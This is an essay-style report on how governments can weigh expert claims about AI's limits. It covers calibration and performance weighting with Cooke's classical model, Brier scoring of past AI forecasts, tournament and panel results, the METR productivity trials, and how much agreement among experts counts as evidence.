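Research on COVID-19 resembles AI research more closely, because it moved fast and governments acted on papers before other scientists had reviewed them. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) asked groups to judge 100 claims from such papers through a structured process that let people revise their estimates after interacting with their peers. The researchers then ran 29 large replications. Beginners classified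 69% of the claims correctly and more experienced participants 61%, a difference that was not statistically significant. "Experienced" meant practised at evaluating quantitative social science, and neither group had expertise in all the subjects covered.

Marcoci and colleagues also describe an earlier project in which experts predicted the results of 22 tests that applied established theories to new settings. The experts were right half the time. Many claims about AI limits require the same kind of judgement, since they apply what researchers know about today's models to models that nobody has built.

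### How listeners react to disagreement, interests and doubt

Officials hear experts contradict one another, and they often learn who pays those experts. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on how readers use such information. The participants were 105 Australian students, 110 people from 22 countries and 105 other Australians. Each person read 16 short news articles in which a scientist announced a finding and a second expert called it debatable. The researchers varied whether this critic worked in the relevant field and had a stake in the finding, such as a job at a company that it would hurt.

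All three groups trusted the original scientist less when the critic came from the relevant field. Among the students, average trust was 5.8 out of 10 with such a critic and 6.5 with a critic from another field. Whether the critic had a stake made a small difference to the students' trust in the original scientist and no detectable overall difference in the other two groups. Readers in the third experiment trusted a critic with a stake less than one without (4.0 versus 5.0), but they did not trust the original scientist any more as a result.

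Disclosing a witness's funding may therefore lower the witness's standing without removing the doubts the witness has raised. Some readers may have missed the disclosure, since those in the third experiment were better at recognising the critic's expertise than the critic's stake. The articles also covered politically neutral topics, and legislators may look harder at interests when a large company testifies about its own products.

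Experts lose less trust by admitting uncertainty than by contradicting one another. Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, reviewed studies of health messages and found that scientists can usually acknowledge a gap in knowledge without losing trust, while disagreement among experts tends to reduce it. Another review, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, describes a similar result for the claim that aluminium is linked to Alzheimer's disease. People found the source less credible when half of the experts affirmed the link and half denied it than when all the experts agreed that the matter was uncertain. A panel that wants legislators to trust it therefore has a reason to describe a real split as shared uncertainty. Officials can guard against this by asking for each member's own estimate.

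The way experts express uncertainty can also affect trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) compared expressing uncertainty in words with giving a numerical range, in four experiments and a trial on the BBC News website. Gretton and Mastroianni cite it as evidence that a vague sentence about uncertainty can cause more distrust than a range, although the effects are fairly small.

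Experts who hide their doubts can lose trust later. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) gave people either a confident announcement about a vaccine's effectiveness or one that included a range and an explanation. When participants then learned that the vaccine worked less well than announced, their trust in the government's representative generally fell, but less so among those who had heard the uncertain version.

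These experiments measured trust, and none tested whether readers believed the right expert. A ministry has to test its advisers to find out which ones are accurate.

### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed such a test in 1988, which became known as the classical model. According to Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), it was a key aid to decisions during the long volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, and analysts have also used it in public health and civil aviation safety.

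Analysts first write seed questions, which are questions from the experts' own field whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn but the experts do not. For each one, an expert gives three numbers: a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high value it has a 5% chance of exceeding. The experts then answer the ministry's questions in the same way.

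The three numbers divide the possible answers into four bands. If an expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall in the lowest band, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. The calibration score measures how badly the actual shares, s₁ to s₄, depart from those figures over N seed questions:

D = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂/0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃/0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄/0.05)]

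A band that contains no true answers adds nothing to the sum. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance. Analysts read it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 1 is good, and a score near 0 means that a perfectly calibrated expert would rarely do this badly.

An expert could earn a good calibration score by giving enormous ranges, so the model also rewards precision. Analysts choose a background range for each question, wide enough to hold every expert's numbers and the true answer. They then work out what fraction of that range each of the expert's four bands covers, b₁ to b₄:

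information = 0.05 ln(0.05/b₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/b₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/b₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/b₄)

The information score is zero for an expert who spreads their probability evenly over the whole range, and it rises as the middle bands get narrower. Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their average information score on the seed questions.

Suppose a ministry consults three experts, Ito, Novak and Reyes, and asks them ten seed questions about unpublished test results, each answered on a scale from 0 to 100. To keep the arithmetic simple, each expert gives the same range for every question, and all three give 50 as their middle value. Ito's range contains nine of the ten true answers, and the tenth lies below it. Her D is 1.50, which gives a calibration score of 0.68. Her two middle bands each cover a fifth of the scale and her two outer bands each cover three-tenths,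 so her information score is 0.55.

| Expert | Low and high values | True answers in each band | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ito | 30 and 70 | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 89% |
| Novak | 45 and 55 | 2, 3, 2, 3 | 0.014 | 1.76 | 0.025 | 6% |
| Reyes | 10 and 90 | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.037 | 0.020 | 5% |

Novak would probably sound the most authoritative at a hearing because he gives the narrowest ranges, but half of the true answers fell outside them. Reyes's ranges contained every true answer but were almost always too wide to be useful. Novak still gets slightly more weight than Reyes, because his narrow ranges make up for some of his errors. The full model prevents this by ignoring every expert whose calibration score is below a cutoff. Analysts choose the lowest cutoff that gives the combined panel its best result on the seed questions.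 With a cutoff between 0.014 and 0.55, Novak drops out, Ito's weight rises to 95% and Reyes keeps 5%.

Now suppose the ministry asks how likely it is that no AI system will pass a certain test within a year. Ito says 30%, Novak 95% and Reyes 50%. The simple average is 58%, and the weighted figure is 31%. Using the weights would change the ministry's conclusion from thinking that the limit will probably hold to thinking that it probably won't.

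### Whether the weights improve the answers

*Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* (Colson and Cooke) reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 applications of the classical model were statistically accurate. Experts differ a great deal, so a method for identifying the good ones would be valuable.

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compares performance weights with equal weights on the same 33 studies. Organisations such as the European Commission and the US Environmental Protection Agency had commissioned the studies, each of which had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. Performance weights got the better combined score (calibration multiplied by information) in 32 of the 33. But the comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to judge them, which favours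 performance weights.

Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights on 80% of each study's seed questions, tested them on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would happen about one time in a thousand. On average, the combined score for performance weights was 1.4 times that for equal weights, down from 3.4 times in the first comparison. In one study, labelled San Diego, equal weights did better on every split.

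The advantage came from precision. On questions not used to set the weights, the performance-weighted panels' answers were about twice as informative as those of the equally weighted panels, but their calibration scores were only about three-quarters as high. Colson and Cooke consider that loss small, because individual experts' calibration scores often differ by a factor of thousands. An official deciding whether to prepare for a rare disaster might disagree, since an overly narrow range could leave the disaster out.

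Other researchers had found less favourable results. Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time, used the remaining questions to set the experts' weights, and tested those weights on the removed question. Performance weights did better in 9 of the 14 studies he tried, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies but no significant advantage when they extended the analysis to 40.

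Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against his method, because removing a question shifts weight towards the experts who did worst on it. He gave the example of a coin that has landed heads and tails equally often. One expert puts the chance of heads at 80% and the other at 20%, so they deserve equal weight and their combined forecast is 50%. If an analyst removes one of the tails, the remaining record has one more heads than tails, and the first expert gets four times the weight of the second. The panel then gives the missing tail a 32% chance. This bias is real, but it does not show how well his method would have done in a fair test.

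Cooke also has an interest in the result, since he invented the model and co-wrote its main validation study. Goldman would count that against the study. But Cooke made the data from 45 earlier studies available to other researchers, and his critics used them. Analysts consult experts about quantities that nobody can observe, so neither side can easily test the model on those quantities, and nearly all of the validation compares seed questions with other seed questions.

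### Writing seed questions about AI

Burgman and colleagues say that seed questions should resemble the questions experts will answer for the real decision. For AI, an official could base these questions on test results that a laboratory or government institute has not yet published, but experts who work for AI companies may already have seen them. New models also appear so often that a question about the best current score can become useless before the panel meets.

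The calibration score treats the seed questions as independent, but questions about AI often are not. Suppose all ten are about the next major model's scores on various tests, and the model turns out so much stronger than a cautious expert expected that all ten answers fall above her ranges. The formula puts the probability of a well-calibrated expert missing this badly below one in a trillion, although she may have made only one mistake about one model. An expert who happened to expect a strong model would get nearly all the weight. Analysts can reduce the problem by including questions about chip prices, sales or software failures, but those are less closely related to what the ministry wants to know.

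Even well-chosen seed questions would mostly test short-range knowledge, and someone who can estimate next month's benchmark scores may have no special insight into the next ten years of AI. On Montserrat, analysts used the model during a single volcano's eruption, which lasted more than two decades. But an official judging a claim that today's methods can never produce some ability has to consider systems that may work quite differently from the ones in the seed questions.

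The model also depends on having at least one good expert. In the 33 studies, performance weights had an average advantage of 1.54 times when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.05, and 1.14 times when it was not. There may be no such expert on long-range questions about AI. A ministry could reasonably use performance weights for estimates that resemble the seed questions, such as what AI systems will be able to do next quarter. For forecasts of AI capabilities in 2035, it could report the spread of its experts' opinions instead.

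The experts would also have to agree to take the test. Only one of the 124 people at Burgman's workshops refused to make their estimates available, but the questions were about weeds, frogs and diseases. A prominent AI researcher has more to lose from a poor score, especially if the ministry publishes it.

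## Forecasts about AI that have been scored

For most of AI's history, a ministry could not have looked up how accurate past predictions about AI had been. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, reviewed a database of 257 predictions and found 95 that implied a date for human-level AI. More than a third of these dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' dates were similar to those of non-experts, and recent predictions resembled old ones whose dates had already passed.

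Armstrong and Sotala drew on the psychologist James Shanteau, who found that experts develop skill mainly where tasks repeat and feedback comes quickly, as in weather forecasting. People who predict human-level AI have neither advantage, and someone who predicts it 20 years ahead may wait 20 years to learn of a mistake.

At least one early claim about AI's limits held up well. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the AI programs of his day would run into obstacles their designers had not foreseen. An official who relied on credentials in computing would have ignored him, but when Armstrong, Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh reviewed several famous predictions in 2014, they judged him largely right about the programs he was criticising.

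More recently, researchers have collected forecasters' probabilities that AI will achieve certain results within a few years. Enough of those deadlines have passed for an outsider to compare the forecasters' accuracy.

### How to score a probability

The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the same squared gap that Huang subtracted from 1 to score her simulated scientists, with an outcome of 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

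Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

Without the subtraction, lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 100% chance to something that happens scores 0, and one who gives it a 0% chance scores 1. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

In 2025, AI reached a gold-medal score at the olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and a group of subject experts had given it 8.6%. The superforecasters' forecast scores (0.023 − 1)², or 0.955, and the experts' scores (0.086 − 1)², or 0.835. Since 0 is the best possible score and 1 is the worst, both are very poor, though the experts' is slightly better.

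If AI had not won the medal, the superforecasters would have scored 0.0005 and the experts 0.0074. The superforecasters would then have beaten the experts by only 0.007, whereas they lost by 0.119 when AI won it. Over many similar questions, the superforecasters would still have scored better overall if fewer than about one in 18 of the events happened.

The formula rewards honesty. If the true chance of an event is q and a forecaster announces p, the average penalty is

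q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster cannot change the last term, and the first is smallest when p equals q, so anyone who exaggerates or hedges should expect a worse score. But an adviser may care more about other things, such as the attention that a bold claim attracts.

Another way to compare two forecasters is to divide the probabilities they gave to what actually happened. The experts gave 8.6% and the other group 2.3%, a likelihood ratio of about 3.7. An official who had trusted the two groups equally before the olympiad should now favour the experts' view of AI mathematics by 3.7 to 1. The Brier score barely separates the two forecasts, but a government planning for rare events would treat a chance of one in 43 quite differently from one in 12.

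### The tournament of 2022

These olympiad forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran in 2022. In the tournament, 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and some about the end of the century. The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade one another, and whether accurate short-term forecasters had distinctive views about the long term.

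By mid-2025 the answers to 38 questions were known. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had put on the AI results that came about:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
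| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal score at the mathematical olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Both groups expected slower AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off every time. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, where the superforecasters' greater scepticism made their forecasts more accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

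Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants scored only 0.18 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the individual scores were spread) better than the least accurate, and the difference was not statistically significant. Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored about as well as a participant at the 3rd percentile. On these questions, an official would have done about equally well overall by consulting a specialist or a proven generalist, and much worse by consulting a member of the public.

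Two mechanical rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend, were at least as accurate as the typical individual participant. They did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that never happened or quantities that change slowly. Benchmark scores were climbing steeply, so the no-change rule's success cannot have come from the AI questions. A ministry can still use simple extrapolation as a minimum standard and ask any adviser who departs from the trend to explain why.

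Pooling the participants' answers improved accuracy much more than choosing between the groups. The median of all forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, and it did not beat trend extrapolation. Group averages also did well in Burgman's workshops. But a median only cancels errors that point in different directions, so it will underestimate AI when nearly everyone does.

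Forecasters in other contests also underestimated progress, though reviewers disagree about who did worst. From 2021 to 2023, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, collected forecasts of scores on MATH and other benchmarks. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters on the Hypermind platform underestimated progress the most. Machine learning researchers had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters had not. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which also cites Steinhardt, concludes instead that experts underestimated progress even more than forecasters did. The reviewers may be counting different people as experts. Officials can learn from either review that both groups were too cautious about benchmarks, but they cannot be sure which group to prefer.

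### Sixty-five to one

If the four results were independent, the experts' figures would imply a chance of about one in 500 that all four would occur, and the superforecasters' figures would imply about one in 32,000. The evidence would then favour the experts over the superforecasters by about 65 to 1, which is the product of the four likelihood ratios in the table.

The multiplication is valid only if the four results are independent, and they aren't. All four questions were about how fast the same kind of AI system would improve. Anyone who underestimated that pace in 2022 would have got all four wrong through one mistake, just as a cautious expert could fail ten seed questions about a single new model.

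If each group believed that any AI able to win the medal would also have reached the other three scores, its chance of all four results would equal its chance of the medal, which was 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. The ratio would then fall from 65 to 3.7. The forecasters probably believed something in between, but since the results share a common cause, the fair ratio is much nearer to 3.7. Steinhardt's contests add little evidence, because they used some of the same benchmarks during the same surge in language models.

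The result also depends on which questions are chosen. Multiplying the ratios for hydrogen prices and carbon capture would probably put the superforecasters ahead, and over all 38 questions neither group is ahead. The record therefore supports a modest preference for AI specialists on questions about AI test scores, but not on questions about electricity prices or even how fast businesses will adopt AI.

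### Whether near-term accuracy says anything about the long term

The organisers had hoped to use near-term accuracy to judge whose views about the rest of the century to trust. But the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants had no distinctive view of those risks.

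The test was weak because it had only 38 questions, and most of them had nothing to do with AI. Someone who misjudged the price of hydrogen might still understand language models. More questions can be scored in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

A later project by the same institute suggests that more data may not settle the matter. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes the project in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). Among the 22 participants, those worried about AI put the risk that it would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. They spent 50 to 100 hours on the arguments, then estimated how the answers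 to various questions due by 2030 would change their minds. By their own estimates, the most useful question would narrow the gap of about 25 percentage points by only about one point.

The sceptics and the worried group disagreed far less about what AI would be able to do. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant domains. They disagreed mostly about when the danger would come. An official who hears two experts disagree about AI should therefore ask each for a forecast of capabilities before treating the disagreement as one about limits. Some of it may be about how well societies cope with powerful technology, which benchmark results can't settle.

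### The million-dollar question

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven problems, the Millennium Prize problems. Mathematicians had solved one of them by 2025, when a panel of specialists forecast when AI would solve another. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel, whose 339 experts come from industry, universities and policy organisations and answer monthly surveys.

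LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the results of an expert survey that ran in August and September 2025. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. The median was 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040, although a quarter of the experts gave at least 50% for 2030. OpenAI announced its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem a year after the survey, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alpöge and Claude followed in November 2026. In the ordinary sense of the words, AI had solved or substantially helped to solve two Millennium problems more than a year before the end of 2027.

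The forecast is harder to score because the panel's question sets its own conditions for a "yes". The Clay Institute must credibly report that a solution was found by AI, or by people who testify that AI substantially assisted them. The assistance counts as substantial only if at least three of five specialist mathematicians agree that the AI-assisted part is original and important, and that people probably could not have produced it without AI. If there is no credible report by the deadline, the question resolves as "no".

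The Clay Mathematics Institute has responded to both proofs. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) appeared two weeks after the Riemann announcement. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026), the institute holds that a computer check alone does not satisfy the prize rules, because mathematicians must also understand the proof and broadly accept it. The rules also require publication in an approved outlet and at least two years of scrutiny, according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*.

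The forecasting question, though, requires only a credible report of a solution, not the award of the prize, and the institute could issue such a report without waiting two years. OpenAI does not intend to claim the money, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, has to decide what counts. The median expert's 10% forecast will get a Brier score of 0.81 if the answer is "yes" and 0.01 if it is "no".

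Many of the panellists who gave low figures pointed out that the prize's two-year wait made 2027, and even 2030, almost impossible whatever AI achieved. They were partly forecasting how a prize committee would behave, so an official who read the panel's 10% as an estimate of AI's mathematical ability would have misunderstood some of the forecasts.

The panellists' written reasons are easier to check than the number. Panellists who gave low forecasts often argued that current language models were fundamentally unable to do such work, which would need "entirely new architectures" or a creativity that pattern-matching cannot supply. But Alpöge worked with Claude, a language model, and OpenAI's agents ran on an unreleased company model. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that about 10,000 agents worked together and had a proof after 88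 hours. Any panellist who denied that language models could ever solve such a problem was wrong about the method, however the question is resolved under its terms.

High forecasters had often cited the chief executive of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, within a year or a year and a half. The problem was Navier–Stokes, and a rival company solved it about 20 months later. Low forecasters could cite the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about these problems. The executive's forecast was much more accurate, although he had a product to sell and the president did not.

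People also contributed to the Navier–Stokes result, which could matter if the five mathematicians ever have to vote. Quanta Magazine reports that the winning approach relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed without AI. Martínez-Zoroa said it would have been nice for the two of them to finish the problem themselves. A mathematician on the panel could reasonably think that the pair might have done so within a few years.

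Different wording would have changed the verdict on the same events. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a question on a public forecasting site, requires an AI system to work independently and its proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Alpöge guided Claude, so the Riemann proof would probably fail the first condition. The median answer from 17 forecasters was December 2035. A ministry that commissions forecasts should decide beforehand which event it cares about and publish the question's terms along with the percentage.

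Superforecasters and the public answered the Millennium question much as the experts did, so the early proofs don't show which group an official should trust. A track record can only distinguish between forecasters who made different predictions. It can do so among the experts, a quarter of whom put the probability for 2030 at 50% or more, while another quarter put it at 10% or less.

### The records of Kokotajlo and Cotra

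Forecasters sometimes earn a reputation from one striking success. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of AI's development. It described training runs costing $100 million, models that improve by writing out their reasoning, developers spending more computation on each answer, and American export controls on AI chips. All four developments came about.

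Goldman argued that luck is unlikely to explain a correct answer when a question has very many possible answers, and that supports Kokotajlo. Few people in 2021 were discussing chip export controls, and a random guess would not have produced them. But the essay is a story without probabilities, so nobody can compute its Brier score, and judging it requires deciding which of its many statements count. Its passages about AI-driven propaganda and censorship dividing the internet into separate ideological territories are far harder to mark right or wrong than its prediction of chip export controls.

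Selection is also a problem. Many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and readers went back to this essay because it had turned out well. With enough writers, one would have looked prescient even if none had special insight. An official can reasonably give Kokotajlo a hearing because of the essay. To give his current forecasts extra weight, the official would want a series of dated probabilities that he had committed to in advance.

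Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026 is easier to examine because she published her numbers and her reasoning. On 14 January, she gave a median of 24 hours for the longest time horizon in December, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40 hours.

She started from the trend since 2019, which implied slightly under 20 hours by December, and raised the figure in case the faster recent pace was real. If she had projected January's record of five hours entirely at the faster pace that Williams cites, she would have got 40 to 80 hours. Extrapolation did well in the 2022 tournament, but it requires choosing when the trend begins, and here that choice roughly tripled the answer.

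Seven weeks later, after a new model reached about 12 hours, Cotra said her forecast had been much too conservative and guessed that the figure would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. The test contained 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and the new model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. It had not yet passed even her lower figure, so her claim that the forecast was too conservative was itself a forecast.

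She also doubted that METR, where she now works, could write enough long tasks to measure such systems. If she is right, the December figure will be too uncertain to show how wrong her forecast was. Officials should still prefer an adviser who publishes a range and explains publicly why it now looks wrong. Anderson's tests count against experts who repeat a claim without answering objections to it, and Cotra criticised her own claim before the deadline.

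### When forecasters expected too much

A run of underestimates does not justify raising every AI forecast, as a trial of AI-assisted programming shows. For METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked for years on large, widely used software projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI tools, and measured how long it took.

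Before starting, the programmers forecast that AI would cut their working time by 24%. Outside economists predicted a cut of 39%, and outside machine learning experts predicted 38%. The programmers actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. The uncertainty range was 2% to 39% longer, so the slowdown might have been slight, but every group had predicted a substantial gain.

Afterwards the programmers still believed that AI had saved them about 20% of their time. They had kept track of the time, yet they did not notice that they were slower. Personal experience with AI tools therefore does not give experts the quick feedback that Shanteau thought they need, unless someone measures the result. A minister who hears from a software company that its staff work much faster with AI should ask how the company knows.

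The trial also tested forecasts about productivity, which the benchmark questions did not cover. Participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated how well AI would do on benchmarks, whereas the economists and machine learning experts overestimated how much a system with good test scores would help skilled people in code they already knew well. Naam's comparison of benchmark estimates with company data found a gap in the same direction. An adviser's record of forecasting test scores is therefore a poor basis for correcting their productivity forecasts, and the correction might go in the wrong direction.

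METR no longer found a slowdown in its second trial, which it began in August 2025 with newer tools and reported on in February 2026. Ten programmers from the original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

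METR believes that the true gains were larger. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had left out some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, so the trial missed many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. METR decided to redesign the experiment. The 2025 result came from 16 people using early-2025 tools. Anyone who cited it as proof that AI slows programmers down would have turned it into a claim about the limits of AI, and that claim would have been doubtful within a year.

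## Counting experts: surveys, open letters and consensus

For most claims about AI limits, officials have no scored forecasts, so they often count the experts on each side. Anderson and Grundmann both advise laypeople to go by what most specialists believe. That advice depends on each additional expert adding new information, but many AI experts read the same papers, cite the same test scores and follow the same few leading researchers.

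### What one more expert adds

Goldman uses probability to work out when agreement is evidence. Let H be the claim in dispute, such as "no AI system will pass a certain test by the end of 2028". Suppose an official who gives H even odds learns that an expert, X, believes it. If X would believe H 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, X's opinion has a likelihood ratio of 4. That raises the official's odds to 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%.

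A second expert, Y, then agrees with X. Goldman shows that Y's agreement adds evidence only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is false)

The vertical bar means "given that", so Y must be more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. The official divides the left side by the right and multiplies the odds by the result.

Suppose Y's own judgement is as good as X's, but Y sometimes just copies X. The official's final probability depends on how often Y copies:

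| How Y forms an opinion | Chance Y agrees if H is true | Chance Y agrees if H is false | Ratio | Official's probability for H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never copies X | 80% | 20% | 4 | 94% |
| Copies X half the time | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 86% |
| Always copies X | 100% | 100% | 1 | 80% |

When Y never copies X, the two experts are conditionally independent, meaning that, given the truth, Y's opinion does not depend on X's. They will still often agree, because both tend to be right. When Y always copies X, Y's opinion gives the official no further evidence. Goldman points out that even someone who sides with X only 40% of the time adds nothing if they do so equally often whether X is right or wrong.

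Dissent from an expert who often copies another, however, counts as much as an independent expert's, because it shows that the expert was not copying this time. If Y copies X half the time but disagrees with X about H, the chance of that disagreement was 10% if H is true and 40% if it is false, so Y's opinion cancels X's completely. Officials should therefore give more weight to a researcher who breaks with their own school than to another who supports it.

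A small group can also outweigh a large one. Suppose a leader and ten blind followers believe H, two independent experts reject it, and all have X's accuracy. The eleven together multiply the odds of H by 4, and the two divide them by 16. An official who started undecided should then give H a 20% probability, despite the eleven-to-two vote in its favor.

Goldman describes two ways in which Y can be at least partly independent of X. Y may have reached the opinion without X, for instance by running a separate experiment. Or Y may have started from X's reasons, looked for objections that X had missed, and found that none worked. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that novices may assume independence unless they have evidence against it. Goldman disagrees, because people in the same field have very often learned from the same third person.

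Even unanimous agreement among experts can justify only limited confidence. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a mistake common to the whole field, such as faith in a flawed benchmark, would lead every expert to believe a claim even if it were false. Unanimous agreement is then at most 20 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. An official who starts out 50% confident in the claim should therefore not go above about 95%, whether ten experts agree or ten thousand.

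### What surveys of AI researchers have found

For a 2025 report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked researchers whether scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence. Of the 475 respondents, 76% thought this unlikely or very unlikely. This is probably the best-known expert survey result supporting a claim about AI's limits.

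The survey result supports a narrower claim than people often take from it. The question gave no date, and it left "current approaches" for each respondent to interpret. Someone who thought that bigger pre-training runs would not be enough without other advances could give the same answer as someone who thought neural networks were a dead end. Neither had to believe that AI would stop improving or that general intelligence was impossible by another route.

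*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger survey, in which 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals forecast when machines would outperform humans at every task. Their combined forecast, assuming science continued undisrupted, gave a 10% chance of this happening by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The survey a year earlier had put the 50% date at 2060. These forecasts are now historical, since the researchers made them in October 2023, before developers released models that reason step by step before answering.

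AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, reached 18,459 working email addresses and got replies from 15% of them, counting anyone who answered at least one question. If 60% of those who replied held some view, the share among everyone invited could in principle be anything from 9% to 94%. The extremes are implausible because they would require the people who didn't reply to be almost unanimous, but people who find the subject exciting or alarming may well be more willing to fill in a questionnaire. In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe steps they took to reduce and measure this kind of bias.

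The wording of the questions probably mattered more than non-response. When the researchers asked about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the 50% date moved from 2047 to 2116. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) attributes most of the variation in public forecasts of general intelligence to people using different definitions. Definitions explain some of the variation, but they do not explain this gap very well, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that could do every task better than people could also do every occupation. It seems more likely that many researchers had no settled date in mind and produced one in response to the wording. A ministry that quoted only 2047, or only 2116, would have given its minister a false impression of precision.

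The newest results come from LEAP, the panel that also made forecasts about the Millennium problems. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers its survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panellists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition required a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median estimate was 80% among both experts and superforecasters.

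Experts who were told to assume that general intelligence would eventually be developed gave 2050 as their median year, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The institute's heading gives the median forecast as "by 2050" but omits the assumption. Multiplying these chances by the median estimate that it will happen at all gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% sometime between 2050 and 2065. The calculation is rough, because the person with the median answer to one question may not have given the median answer to the other.

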